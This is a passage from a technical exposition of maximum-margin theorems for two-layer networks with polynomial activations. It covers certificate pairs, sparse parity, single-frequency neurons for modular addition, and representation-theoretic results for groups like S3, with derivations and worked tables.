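Equality holds only if every neuron with nonzero weights points in a direction that reaches M. Finding the best network therefore starts with finding the best single neuron.

The remaining question is how long each neuron should be, and the answer depends on the norm. The outer exponent b of an L2,b norm (the power applied to each neuron's length) determines which lengths make Σ ℓ_i^ν as large as possible. For a network of degree 3 with norm 1, the sum comes out as follows:

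| Norm | Constraint on the lengths | Σ ℓ³ with one neuron | Σ ℓ³ with eight equal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (b = 2) | Σ ℓ² = 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| L2,3 | Σ ℓ³ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2,4 | Σ ℓ⁴ = 1 | 1 | 1.68 |

When b is smaller than ν, the best network for a given weighting q puts its whole budget into one neuron. When b is larger than ν, it spreads the budget equally over all its neurons. When b = ν, the split makes no difference, so any set of optimal neurons, with any lengths that use up the budget, is a best network for q.

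The proof needs this freedom to satisfy condition 1. Neuron A has the best possible average lead on two-bit parity but a lead of zero on half the inputs. Mixing it with neuron B evens out the leads without lowering the average. Under the plain L2 norm, this task has no certificate pair, because the best network for any weighting is a single neuron. That neuron's average lead is positive but its smallest lead is not, so some other weighting gives it a lower average. A maximum-margin network for the L2 norm still exists, but this method cannot identify it. Morwani and colleagues remark that their analysis also gives the best lengths when b differs from ν, but without the flexibility to build θ*.

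The theorem on modular addition uses the L2,3 norm because its proof needs the outer exponent to equal the network's degree, which is 3 for the quadratic network. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has degree 2, so the matching norm is the ordinary Euclidean one. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that a network of degree 2 with two answers and infinitely many neurons has the maximum margin if and only if it belongs to a certificate pair. The same is true of a finite network with b = ν and two answers if it has more neurons than there are examples, because it then has enough neurons to produce any mixture of leads.

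In Chizat and Bach's work, the weighting is also the limit of the examples' shares in the gradient of the loss during training. These shares shift toward the worst examples as the weights grow. Their result that training ends at a maximum-margin classifier relies on this limit. The result holds only if the shares and the distribution of the neurons converge and the starting neurons cover all directions. Morwani and colleagues do not follow training, and choose a weighting q that makes the algebra work.

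### The theorem on sparse parity

For parity, the natural guess is to weight all 2^n inputs equally, because no input is inherently harder than another. If we flip one bit in every input and the sign of that bit's weights, and also swap the two output weights when the bit is relevant, any network becomes another with the same norm and the same set of leads.

Under this weighting, the average lead of a single neuron is w₊ − w₋ times the average of y(u·x)^k. Expanding (u·x)^k gives a sum of terms, each a product of k weights and the corresponding k bits. The answer y is itself a product of the k relevant bits. A product of bits averages to zero over all inputs unless each bit appears an even number of times. The only terms that survive are those that contain each relevant bit exactly once, and there are k! of them, one for each order. The average lead of the neuron is therefore

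k! (w₊ − w₋) × (product of the k relevant input weights).

We now fix the neuron's length at 1. Weights on irrelevant bits use up length without adding to this expression, so they are zero in the best neuron. Any part that w₊ and w₋ have in common also adds nothing, so w₋ = −w₊, and |w₊ − w₋| is √2 times the length of w. We then maximize the product of k + 1 numbers, the absolute values of the k relevant weights and the length of w, subject to their squares adding up to 1. The product is largest when each number equals 1/√(k + 1). With signs that make the whole expression positive, this gives M = k!·√(2(k + 1)^−(k+1)).

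Take k = 4, where M = 24 · √(2/3125) ≈ 0.607. One optimal neuron has four relevant weights of 1/√5 and output weights of ±1/√10. Its leads on the 16 patterns of relevant bits are far from equal:

| Number of −1s among the relevant bits | Patterns | Correct answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | +1 | 6.48 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | 0 |

The average is 0.607, although the neuron gets half the patterns wrong and is undecided on six others. Almost all of that average comes from the two patterns the neuron responds to most strongly.

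A mixture of eight neurons removes the imbalance. Their relevant weights cover every combination of signs, with a combination and its reverse counted as one because the two neurons compute the same output. In each neuron, the sign of w₊ is the product of those signs, and each neuron gets an eighth of the budget. On any input, up to an overall sign, one neuron matches all the relevant bits and contributes 0.81, four differ from the bits in one place and contribute −0.05 each, and the other three contribute nothing. The lead is 0.607 on every input, so condition 1 holds and the network forms a certificate pair with the equal weighting.

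The same cancellation works for every k. Any product of bits that lacks one of the relevant bits appears with opposite signs in neurons that differ only in the sign of that bit's weight. Only the product of all k bits remains. Morwani and colleagues conclude, in their Theorem 8, that with at least 2^(k−1) neurons the largest normalized margin for the L2,k+1 norm is

γ* = k!·√(2(k + 1)^−(k+1)).

In every network that reaches it, each neuron with nonzero weights satisfies these conditions:

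- The weights on all irrelevant bits are zero.
- The weights on the relevant bits all have the same magnitude, which equals the Euclidean length of w, and w₋ = −w₊.
- The product of the relevant input weights has the same sign as w₊ − w₋.

The theorem describes individual neurons, but the tie between inputs also determines how the neurons combine. For k = 2, the lead is proportional to neuron A's share of the budget when the bits are equal and to neuron B's share when they differ. The two leads must be equal, so the shares must be too. Comparing the leads across all inputs shows that, for every k, each of the 2^(k−1) sign combinations must use an equal share of the budget, possibly divided among several neurons. A network with fewer than 2^(k−1) neurons therefore cannot reach this margin.

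The bound also constrains networks whose margin is close to the maximum. If every neuron spends a fraction ε of its squared length on irrelevant bits, the best possible average lead is multiplied by (1 − ε)^((k+1)/2). For k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the margin is at most 77 percent of γ*. A trained network's margin therefore gives information about its weights, and Morwani and colleagues measured it in a run with ten bits, four of them relevant.

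### Learning speed and other Boolean functions

The maximum margin γ* does not depend on the number of irrelevant bits, so for k = 4 it is 0.607 whether there are ten bits or a thousand. Finding the four relevant bits is much harder among a thousand than among ten, however, and most earlier work on parity is about that difficulty. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach (2020), Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022), and others studied how many examples, neurons and training steps a network needs before it answers correctly. Their results do not determine which of the many accurate networks training produces.

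*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these results. In Barak and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples grows roughly as n^(k+1). Kou and colleagues reduce this to about n^(k−1), with a number of training steps that grows only as the logarithm of n. They use a form of stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, in which each gradient update moves a weight by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, or leaves it alone if the gradient is small. The number of queries to the data matches a known lower bound for a broad class of learning methods, up to logarithmic factors.

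Kou and colleagues' proof uses nearly the same network as the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, with u·x again raised to the power k. They first construct a network with zero weight on the irrelevant bits, weights of ±1 on the relevant ones and one neuron for each of the 2^k sign combinations. Its output has the correct sign and the size k!·2^k on every input. They then show that training approximates this network. But their loss on an example is 1 minus y times the network's output, so every unit of lead lowers the loss equally and the worst examples get no extra weight. Minimizing this loss means raising the average lead, which can be done separately for each neuron. Their result shows that, at least for parity, training can find the relevant bits without any pressure to maximize the margin. The spread of sign combinations comes from the random starting weights.

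A result closer to the margin theorems concerns read-once DNFs, which are logical formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D and E)" in which no variable appears in more than one term. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, found that gradient methods converge to compact networks whose neurons line up with the terms of the formula, even though many other networks also make no training errors. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, they proved that the globally optimal KKT points are exactly the networks whose neurons line up with the terms.

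Bronstein and colleagues use a different method of proof. They take any network whose neurons do not line up with the terms and change it slightly to get one whose neurons do line up and whose margin is better. Morwani and colleagues do not need this comparison, because the weighting q* bounds the margins of all networks at once. But Bronstein and colleagues also proved that networks that memorize the training examples are not KKT points, so gradient flow cannot converge to them. A certificate pair gives no such information about training.

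### Maximizing only the average

The one-neuron step is much easier than building a full pair, and later researchers have used it by itself. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, applied it to transitive inference, which means concluding that A implies C from "A implies B" and "B implies C". Their symbols are arranged in many separate chains of implications, called branches. In the simplest version, a small transformer receives two symbols and must determine whether the first implies the second. The negative examples pair symbols from different branches, so the network only has to detect whether both symbols are on the same branch.

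Tong and colleagues treat the average margin as a proxy for the margin itself, and fix the lengths of each neuron's input and output weights separately. They also assume that the transformer attends equally to all its inputs, which measurements on trained models support, and that a neuron's responses to individual symbols all have the same size and differ only in sign. Let μ be the fraction of symbols on a branch to which a neuron responds positively. With many long branches, the average margin of a neuron with a positive output weight is then proportional to

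(average of μ² over the branches) − (average of μ over the branches)²,

which is the variance of μ across branches. It is largest when the neuron responds positively to every symbol on half the branches and negatively to every symbol on the other half. A neuron with a negative output weight does best when the variance is zero, with the same fraction on every branch.

The weights of trained models fit this description. For positive output weights, the fractions cluster near 0 and 1. As the output weights become negative, the fractions gather in a single range. The clustering near 0 and 1 is the stronger evidence, because random starting weights already give nearly equal fractions.

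A high average margin does not guarantee a high margin. The single neuron for k = 4 has the best possible average margin on parity but misclassifies half the patterns. Tong and colleagues do not show that all examples have the same lead in their solution. They derive a plausible form for individual neurons, and the main evidence for it is that it matches trained weights.

### More than two answers

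The reduction to one neuron fails for modular addition, which has p possible answers. The lead is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, and when neurons' outputs are added, the largest wrong logit can be smaller than the sum of each neuron's largest wrong logit. Suppose there are three answers and the first is correct. One neuron produces the logits 2, 1, 0 and another produces 2, 0, 1. Each has a lead of 1, but their summed logits are 4, 1, 1, which gives a lead of 3 rather than 2.

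Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the largest wrong logit with a weighted average of all the wrong ones. For each example, let τ be a list of nonnegative weights on the wrong answers that add up to 1. The class-weighted margin on that example is

g′ = (correct logit) − Σ τ(c) × (logit of c), summed over the wrong answers c.

Because g′ contains no maximum, its value for a network is the sum of its values for the individual neurons. With a weight of ½ on each wrong answer, both neurons in the example have g′ = 1.5, and their sum has g′ = 3. The one-neuron argument then works with g′ in place of g.

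The average of the wrong logits is never above the largest one, so g′ is never smaller than g and can overstate the true lead. A network with logits 4, 2, 0 also has g′ = 3, but its lead is only 2. Morwani and colleagues rule this out with condition C.1, which requires that on every example with positive weight in q*, all wrong answers with positive weight in τ tie for the highest wrong logit of θ*. Then g′ equals g on those examples.

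If θ* has the highest average g′ under q*, condition C.1 holds and q* puts weight only on the examples where the lead of θ* is smallest, then any network θ of norm at most 1 satisfies

smallest lead of θ ≤ average g of θ ≤ average g′ of θ ≤ average g′ of θ* = average g of θ* = smallest lead of θ*,

with all averages taken under q*. As before, any other maximum-margin network must turn every inequality into an equality. All its neurons must therefore be optimal for g′, and all examples with positive weight must have the same lead. The wrong answers with positive weight must also tie in every maximum-margin network, and not only in θ*. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues weight all p² inputs equally and give each of the p − 1 wrong answers the same weight.

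The version of the lookup table that is a KKT point passes two of these tests. It has the same lead over every wrong answer on every input, so condition C.1 holds and no other weighting gives it a lower average. It fails the remaining test because its neurons do not have the highest average g′. The KKT condition only makes each neuron a stationary point of the one-neuron problem, where small changes of direction have no first-order effect on that average. A certificate pair requires every neuron to maximize the average, and for modular addition a neuron that does so has a single frequency.

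## What exactly is predicted for modular addition?

For modular addition, the certificate pair gives the value of γ* and the form of every neuron in a network that reaches it. Morwani and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 7. It covers the network with squares and the full table for a prime p greater than 2, and it assumes at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons. The largest normalized margin for the L2,3 norm is then

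γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

Every network with this margin meets two conditions:

- Each neuron with nonzero weights has a single frequency k between 1 and (p − 1)/2. Its weights are u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + θ_u), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ_v) and w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ_w), with the same height λ in all three lists. The phases satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

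The published statement allows any real λ, but λ has to be positive because a negative λ reverses the sign of the neuron's output and lowers the margin.

Gromov had already written down weights of this form and shown that they solve the task. The theorem adds that no other kind of neuron can appear in a network with the largest margin for this norm. The result depends on the norm, because without one the margin has no maximum. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a study of arithmetic with some wrong labels, leaves out the norm when it restates the theorem.

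### Why each neuron has one frequency

The proof starts with the average class-weighted margin of a single neuron, with all inputs and all wrong answers weighted equally. Of the three terms in the neuron's expanded square, u_a², v_b² and 2u_a v_b, the first two drop out of the average. If a stays fixed while b runs through its p values, the correct answer a + b also takes every value exactly once. The entry of w at the correct answer is then, on average, the same as the entry at a wrong answer, so u_a² favors neither. The same argument removes v_b². The entries of w may as well add up to zero, because adding a constant to all of them shifts every logit equally and only uses up length. With that choice, the average class-weighted margin is

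p/(p − 1) × the average of 2u_a v_b w_(a+b) over all pairs (a, b).

The next step is to write u, v and w as sums of waves. The product of one wave from each list averages to zero over all pairs unless all three have the same frequency. What remains is a sum of triple products of Fourier coefficients, one for each frequency:

4/((p − 1)p²) × Σ |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θ_u(k) + θ_v(k) − θ_w(k)), summed over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2.

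Here θ_u(k) is the phase of the wave of frequency k in u, and likewise for v and w. The problem is to maximize this sum over neurons of length 1. Phases do not affect a neuron's length, so the best neuron has θ_u(k) + θ_v(k) = θ_w(k) at every frequency it uses, which makes each cosine equal to 1.

The sizes of the coefficients affect the neuron's length. Let z_k be the sum of the three squared sizes at frequency k. Plancherel's theorem relates the squared length of a list to the squared sizes of its Fourier coefficients, and it implies that the z_k of a neuron of length 1 add up to at most p/2. For a given z_k, the product of the three sizes is at most (z_k/3)^(3/2), which it reaches when the sizes are equal.

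It remains to divide the budget of p/2 among the frequencies, and the exponent 3/2 determines the answer. If a neuron splits its budget equally between two frequencies, each term falls to 0.354 of what a single frequency would have given, and the two together make only 0.707. With n equal parts, the total is 1/√n of the undivided value. Unequal splits lose as well, so the best neuron puts its whole budget on one frequency. Its average class-weighted margin is

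4/((p − 1)p²) × (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

which is the value of γ* in the theorem. Each of its three cosines has height √(2/(3p)).

This calculation also gives the margin of the lookup table that is a KKT point. Its neurons contain all (p − 1)/2 frequencies with equal weight, so its normalized margin is exactly γ* divided by √((p − 1)/2). Those neurons are not even local maxima of the one-neuron problem, since shifting a little weight to any one frequency raises the average.

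The same one-neuron problem also arises outside margin maximization. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives that, at the start of training with squared error, a neuron with very small weights increases the same sum of triple products. It finds the same best neuron, with the same height, and proves that the sum has no other local maxima.

### Building a network from these neurons

The proof now has to combine these neurons into a network on which all inputs have the same lead and all wrong answers tie. For one frequency k, write C(x) for cos(2πkx/p) and S(x) for sin(2πkx/p). The wave that peaks at the correct answer expands into four products:

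C(a + b − c) = C(a)C(b)C(c) − S(a)S(b)C(c) + S(a)C(b)S(c) + C(a)S(b)S(c).

Two neurons produce each product exactly. For the first product, one neuron has u, v and w all equal to C, and the other has u equal to C but v and w equal to −C. Their outputs add up to

(C(a) + C(b))² C(c) − (C(a) − C(b))² C(c) = 4C(a)C(b)C(c).

The squares of C(a) and C(b) cancel, as they did in the lookup table. The other three products work the same way with shifted phases:

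| Product | θ_u, θ_v, θ_w in one neuron | θ_u, θ_v, θ_w in the other |
|---|---|---|
| C(a)C(b)C(c) | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 180°, 180° |
| −S(a)S(b)C(c) | 90°, −90°, 0° | 90°, 90°, 180° |
| S(a)C(b)S(c) | −90°, 0°, −90° | −90°, 180°, 90° |
| C(a)S(b)S(c) | 0°, −90°, −90° | 0°, 90°, 90° |

In every case θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, so all eight neurons are optimal. Eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies make 4(p − 1) in total, which explains the width in the theorem.

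If all these neurons have the same length, the logit of answer c is proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over all frequencies k. This sum is (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer, where every cosine is 1, and −½ at every wrong answer. All wrong answers therefore tie and the correct answer's lead is the same on every input, so the network forms a certificate pair with the equal weighting.

Morwani and colleagues print the sum at a wrong answer as 0 instead of −½. The proof still holds because it needs only that all wrong answers have the same sum, but the error matters when checking the value of γ* from the construction. With −½, the correct answer leads by p/2, and dividing by the cube of the network's norm gives exactly the stated γ*. With 0, the result would be (p − 1)/p times the stated value.

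### Why every frequency appears

Because the wrong answers tie in every maximum-margin network, the logits on each input equal γ* times the one-hot vector for the correct answer, plus the same constant for every answer. The one-hot vector contains every frequency, but a neuron whose list w is a wave of frequency k can add only waves of frequency k to the logits. If no neuron had frequency k, the logits would lack that frequency, and some wrong answers would have higher logits than others.

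Morwani and colleagues prove this with a Fourier transform over a, b and c together, and conclude that each frequency has at least one neuron. Their argument also implies that the cubed lengths of the neurons at each frequency add up to the same total for every frequency, which is 2/(p − 1) of the network's budget. This is because the one-hot vector requires the same amount of every frequency, and a neuron of length ℓ supplies an amount proportional to ℓ³.

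Addition modulo 5 has two frequencies, so the construction has 16 neurons. The maximum margin is γ* = 0.272/(2.236 × 4) ≈ 0.0304. An optimal neuron of length 1 has cosines with amplitude √(2/15) ≈ 0.365. With frequency 1 and all phases at zero, each of its three lists of weights is approximately 0.37, 0.11, −0.30, −0.30, 0.11.

In the network of norm 1, each of the 16 neurons has a length of about 0.397, so that its cube is 1/16. The correct answer gets a logit of 0.0243 and each of the four wrong answers gets −0.0061, a lead of 0.0304 on all 25 inputs. Suppose now that the eight neurons of frequency 1 take a different share of the budget from the eight of frequency 2:

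| Share of frequency 1 | Lead over wrong answers one step away | Lead over wrong answers two steps away | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0168 | 0.0440 | 0.0168 |
| 75% | 0.0236 | 0.0372 | 0.0236 |
| 50% | 0.0304 | 0.0304 | 0.0304 |
| 25% | 0.0372 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 |

The average over the four wrong answers is 0.0304 in every row because all these networks consist of optimal neurons. The margin equals that average only for the equal split.

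This requires more than the waves that experimenters first noticed. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five of the 56 frequencies available for p = 113. A network with quadratic activations that used only five would not reach the maximum L2,3 margin, but the theorem does not cover their transformer architecture or training on only part of the addition table.

### How much larger is the maximum margin?

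Morwani and colleagues do not calculate how far the lookup table falls short of the maximum margin, but this can be calculated directly from the weights. The table below compares three networks that answer every input correctly. In the lookup table, u, v and w have equal lengths, which gives a larger margin than the published version, where w has entries of ¼ and the margin at p = 71 is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The single-frequency network has the eight neurons described above for one frequency, which share the whole budget.

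| Network | Normalized L2,3 margin | p = 5 | p = 71 | Norm needed for a lead of 1 at p = 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies, one per neuron | 0.272/(√p(p − 1)) | 0.0304 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.9 |
| Lookup table with 2p² neurons | 0.385/p² | 0.0154 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6 |
| One frequency in the whole network | 0.272(1 − cos(2π/p))/p^(3/2) | 0.0168 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 82.5 |

At p = 71 the maximum margin is six times the lookup table's, and the ratio grows roughly as the square root of p/2. The last column shows the same comparison in terms of weight decay. The lookup table needs nearly twice the L2,3 norm of the maximum-margin network to give every correct answer a lead of 1, so a penalty that grows with the cube of the norm is six times as large.

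The single-frequency network has the smallest margin at p = 71, about 1/43 of the lookup table's. On a wave with 71 points, the points next to the peak are almost as high as the peak (0.996 against 1), so the nearest wrong answers almost tie with the correct one. Changing the phases or lengths doesn't increase the margin as long as all neurons share one frequency. The lookup table has a larger margin than this network for every prime from 7 upward.

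A high margin comes from single-frequency neurons that together cover the frequencies evenly. A network in which every neuron is a perfect cosine can still have a lower margin than one whose neurons have no preferred frequency, so a test of the theorem has to check both that each neuron uses a single frequency and that the network covers the frequencies evenly.

The proof also limits how far a network's weights can depart from the prediction while its margin stays close to γ*. If every neuron has at most 90 percent of its squared length on its main frequency, the best possible average is 0.9^(3/2) + 0.1^(3/2) ≈ 0.89 of its maximum, so the margin is at most 89 percent of γ*. A margin of 99 percent of γ* would therefore rule out such a network, but not a few impure neurons with very small weights, which use too little of the budget to lower the margin much.

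### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem fixes the shape of each neuron but leaves two of its three phases free, so the crests of u and v can lie anywhere. It also does not determine which neuron takes which frequency. Two networks trained from different random starting weights could therefore both have the maximum margin and have no neuron in common.

But the phases of different neurons depend on one another. Each neuron produces the wanted wave, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and several unwanted ones, such as waves in a + b + c and in c alone. In a maximum-margin network, the unwanted waves must cancel among the neurons of each frequency. *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives the exact conditions for this cancellation for squared error and shows that six neurons are enough. These six neurons can have equal lengths, with values of θ_w that are 60° apart and a difference θ_u − θ_v that alternates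 between 0° and 180°.

Six neurons of the theorem's form reach the same margin as eight, so 3(p − 1) neurons suffice for the whole network. For p = 71 that is 210 instead of 280. The conditions also show that fewer than six can never work:

1. Some of the unwanted waves depend only on θ_w, and they cancel only if θ_w takes at least three different values.
2. If θ_w takes five values or fewer, the remaining conditions require the neurons that share a value of θ_w to cancel among themselves, so each value needs at least two neurons.
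3. If θ_w takes six values or more, there are at least six neurons already.

The theorem does not fix the number of neurons per frequency above this minimum. One frequency could have six neurons and another sixty, provided that the cubed neuron lengths add up to the same total for each. Counting neurons per frequency therefore tests the theorem only indirectly, and comparing the sums of cubed lengths would be a sharper test.

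For training with squared error, *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) constructs other exact solutions, including some with six neurons per frequency, some with four, and a memorizing solution with p² neurons. All of them have the lowest possible loss, so they can't be distinguished by loss. They can be distinguished by normalized margin, because by the count above, a network with only four neurons at some frequency cannot have the maximum L2,3 margin.

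The proof does not use the assumption that p is prime and works for any odd p above 1. It fails for even p because an even modulus allows a wave of frequency p/2, which alternates between +1 and −1. A neuron made of this wave has an average class-weighted margin √2 times that of any other neuron, so under the equal weighting only these neurons would be optimal. But they give every even answer the same score, so the wrong answers do not tie, and a certificate pair would require a different weighting.

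### Adding more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem from two inputs to any number K of them. The task is to compute a₁ + … + a_K mod p. The neuron now has K lists of input weights, adds up one entry from each and raises the sum to the power K instead of squaring it. Its output is

(u₁(a₁) + … + u_K(a_K))^K w.

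This network has degree K + 1, so the matching norm is L2,K+1. With at least 2^(2K−2) · (p − 1) neurons, the largest normalized margin is

γ* = 2 · K! / ((2K + 2)^((K+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((K−1)/2)).

The neurons have the same form as in the two-input case. In each neuron, all K + 1 lists are cosines with the same frequency and height, and the phases of the input lists add up to the phase of w. Every frequency appears in some neuron. For K = 2, the width and margin are the same as in Theorem 7.

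The proof follows the same steps. The average class-weighted margin becomes a sum of products of K + 1 Fourier coefficients, and the exponent 3/2 becomes (K + 1)/2. Mixing frequencies in a neuron therefore reduces the average more when there are more inputs. Dividing the budget equally among n frequencies reduces it by a factor of √n for two inputs, n for three and n² for five. With five inputs and p = 23, a neuron that divided its budget equally among all 11 frequencies would have less than one percent of the best average.

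The construction grows much faster than the task. The wave cos(2πk(a₁ + … + a_K − c)/p) expands into 2^K products, and producing each one from K-th powers takes 2^(K−1) neurons. For three inputs, for example, four cubes with different signs combine to give 24 times the product of three numbers. Li and colleagues trained networks of exactly the width that the theorem asks for:

| Inputs | p | Frequencies | Neurons per frequency | Neurons in total |
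|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 48 | 32 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 47 | 23 | 128 | 2,944 |
| 5 | 23 | 11 | 512 | 5,632 |

After training, almost all the Fourier power of each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. Both findings agree with the theorem, and random starting weights are not concentrated in this way. The match is somewhat surprising because Li and colleagues trained on only half of each table, whereas the theorem assumes training on the whole table. They compared the form of the weights with the prediction but did not compare the margin.

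Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on the same kind of task and found two-dimensional cosine waves in the attention weights. The theorem does not cover transformers, so this resemblance does not test it. In two-layer transformers, the delay between fitting the training examples and answering new ones shrank as the number of inputs rose from two to five. They connect this to the growing width in their theorem, which they treat as a measure of the task's complexity, but acknowledge that the theorem cannot fully explain the trend. p also fell from 97 to 5 as the number of inputs rose, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding inputs.

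Width may be a misleading measure of complexity for two reasons. First, the theorem gives a sufficient width, which Li and colleagues note may not be the smallest. For two inputs, six neurons per frequency are enough, rather than eight. Second, the rapid growth in width depends on the activation function. Huang and Li construct a network with sine activations that adds any number of inputs modulo p with only 2p neurons, two for each of p frequencies. A sine neuron can add the angles of all its inputs and take the sine of the total, so it does not have to build the wave from products.

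The input weights in that construction are the angles themselves, not cosines. They rise in a straight line and jump back by a full turn whenever they leave the range from −π to π. Huang and Li do not claim that their network has the maximum margin, and a sine network is not homogeneous, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues does not apply to it. But their construction also combines frequencies, and its weights have a different shape because the activation is different. The cosine shape in Theorem 7 is a prediction for networks with a squaring activation and need not hold for other activations.

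## What is predicted for multiplication in other groups?

The order of the inputs does not matter in modular addition, since a + b equals b + a. It does matter in many other operations, such as doing two rearrangements one after the other. Morwani and colleagues applied the certificate method to some of these operations in their Theorem 9, using matrices in place of the waves.

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements a and b into an element ab of the set. The operation is associative, one element (the identity) leaves every element unchanged, and every element g has an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it. The network receives a and b and must output ab. The network with squares is the same as before, except that each list of weights has one entry per group element. The group has |G| elements, and training again covers all |G|² pairs.

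### The six permutations of three objects

S3, the group of permutations of three objects, is the smallest group in which the order of multiplication matters. In a product ab, the permutation b acts first. The six elements are the identity, three swaps of two objects, and two three-cycles, which move every object one place around a circle.

Two elements g and h belong to the same conjugacy class if h = kgk⁻¹ for some element k. For permutations, this means that h is g with the objects relabelled. The three classes of S3 are the identity, the swaps and the three-cycles.

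A representation of dimension d assigns to each element g a d-by-d matrix R(g) so that R(ab) = R(a)R(b). S3 has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the three-cycles, and −1 to the swaps.
- The standard representation has dimension 2. If we label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and R(g) is the matrix of that motion.

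The entries of these matrices form 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 lists of six numbers. The lists are perpendicular to one another, so any list of weights over S3 is a combination of them, just as any list over the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a sum of waves.

The character χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of R(g). It has the same value on all elements of a class:

| Representation | Identity (1 element) | Swaps (3 elements) | Three-cycles (2 elements) |
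|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The value of a character χ never exceeds its value at the identity. If the logit of answer c is χ(abc⁻¹), then no answer has a higher logit than the correct one, c = ab. In modular addition, the corresponding expression is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

### The theorem and its condition

Theorem 9 applies to groups whose irreducible representations all consist of real matrices. This includes the group Sn of all permutations of n objects, for every n, but not modular addition. For an odd modulus, the rotations split into one-dimensional complex representations. Using these in the formula of Theorem 9 would give a margin √2 times too large, so the theorem on modular addition is not a special case of Theorem 9.

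Let d be the dimension of a representation, and let all sums run over the non-trivial irreducible representations. The theorem requires at least 2Σd³ hidden neurons. It also requires

Σ d^1.5 χ(g) < 0

for every element g other than the identity. Under these conditions, the largest normalized margin for the L2,3 norm is

γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5).

In every network with this margin, each neuron uses only one non-trivial representation, meaning that u, v and w are all combinations of the entries of that representation's matrices. Every non-trivial representation appears in at least one neuron.

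For S3 the two dimensions are 1 and 2, so 18 neurons are enough. The condition holds because the sum is −1 + 2.83 · 0 = −1 for a swap and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for a three-cycle. With |G| = 6 and Σd^2.5 = 1 + 5.66 = 6.66, the maximum margin is γ* ≈ 0.0236.

### Why equal weights fail

The proof for modular addition weighted all wrong answers equally. Equal weights fail for S3, as we can see by splitting the allowed L2,3 norm between sign neurons and standard neurons in different proportions. We assume that every neuron in the table has the best possible form for its representation. A wrong answer is "a swap away" if it equals abg for some swap g.

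| Share of the sign representation | Lead over answers a swap away | Lead over answers a three-cycle away | Equal average over the five wrong answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0185 | 0.0278 | 0.0222 | 0.0185 |
| 15% | 0.0236 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 |
| 50% | 0.0355 | 0.0139 | 0.0268 | 0.0139 |
| 100% | 0.0524 | 0 | 0.0314 | 0 |

The equal average is highest for a network made only of sign neurons. Such a network cannot distinguish the correct answer from the two other answers with the same sign, so its margin is zero. The equal average therefore gives only an upper bound of 0.0314 on γ*.

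To see where the preference for the sign representation comes from, let τ(g) be the weight on the wrong answer abg. The best average class-weighted margin of a neuron of length 1 that uses only the representation R is

2 / ((3|G|)^1.5 √d) × (1 − Σ τ(g)χ(g)/d), summed over all g except the identity.

With equal weights, the bracket has the same value for every non-trivial representation, because each one's character sums to zero over the group. The only difference is the factor 1/√d, which is largest for representations of dimension 1. Mixing several representations in one neuron lowers the average, as mixing frequencies does, because the exponent of the budget is again 3/2.

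Morwani and colleagues therefore choose the weights so that all representations reach the same average:

τ(g) = −Σ d^1.5 χ(g) / Σ d^2.5.

For S3 this puts a weight of 0.150 on each of the three wrong answers that are a swap away from the correct one, and 0.275 on each of the two that are a three-cycle away. Sign neurons do badly on the three-cycle answers, so the new weights remove their advantage. Every row of the table now has a weighted average of 0.0236. The network in the second row reaches that value on every wrong answer, so it forms a certificate pair with these weights.

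The condition on the characters ensures that the weights are positive. If a wrong answer had a negative weight, the weighted average could fall below the margin and would no longer bound it.

### Each neuron has a more specific form

The theorem leaves a neuron free to combine the entries of R in any way, but its proof is more restrictive. Let U, V and W be the d-by-d matrices of coefficients, so that u_a is the sum of U_ij R(a)_ij over all entries, and likewise for v and w. The average class-weighted margin is proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UVWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. If ‖U‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of U, then

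trace(UVWᵀ) ≤ ‖UV‖ ‖W‖ ≤ ‖U‖ ‖V‖ ‖W‖.

An optimal neuron needs equality in both steps. Equality in the first makes W a positive multiple of UV. Equality in the second makes all the rows of U and all the columns of V multiples of one vector y. Each of the three matrices then has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. There are unit vectors x, y and z such that

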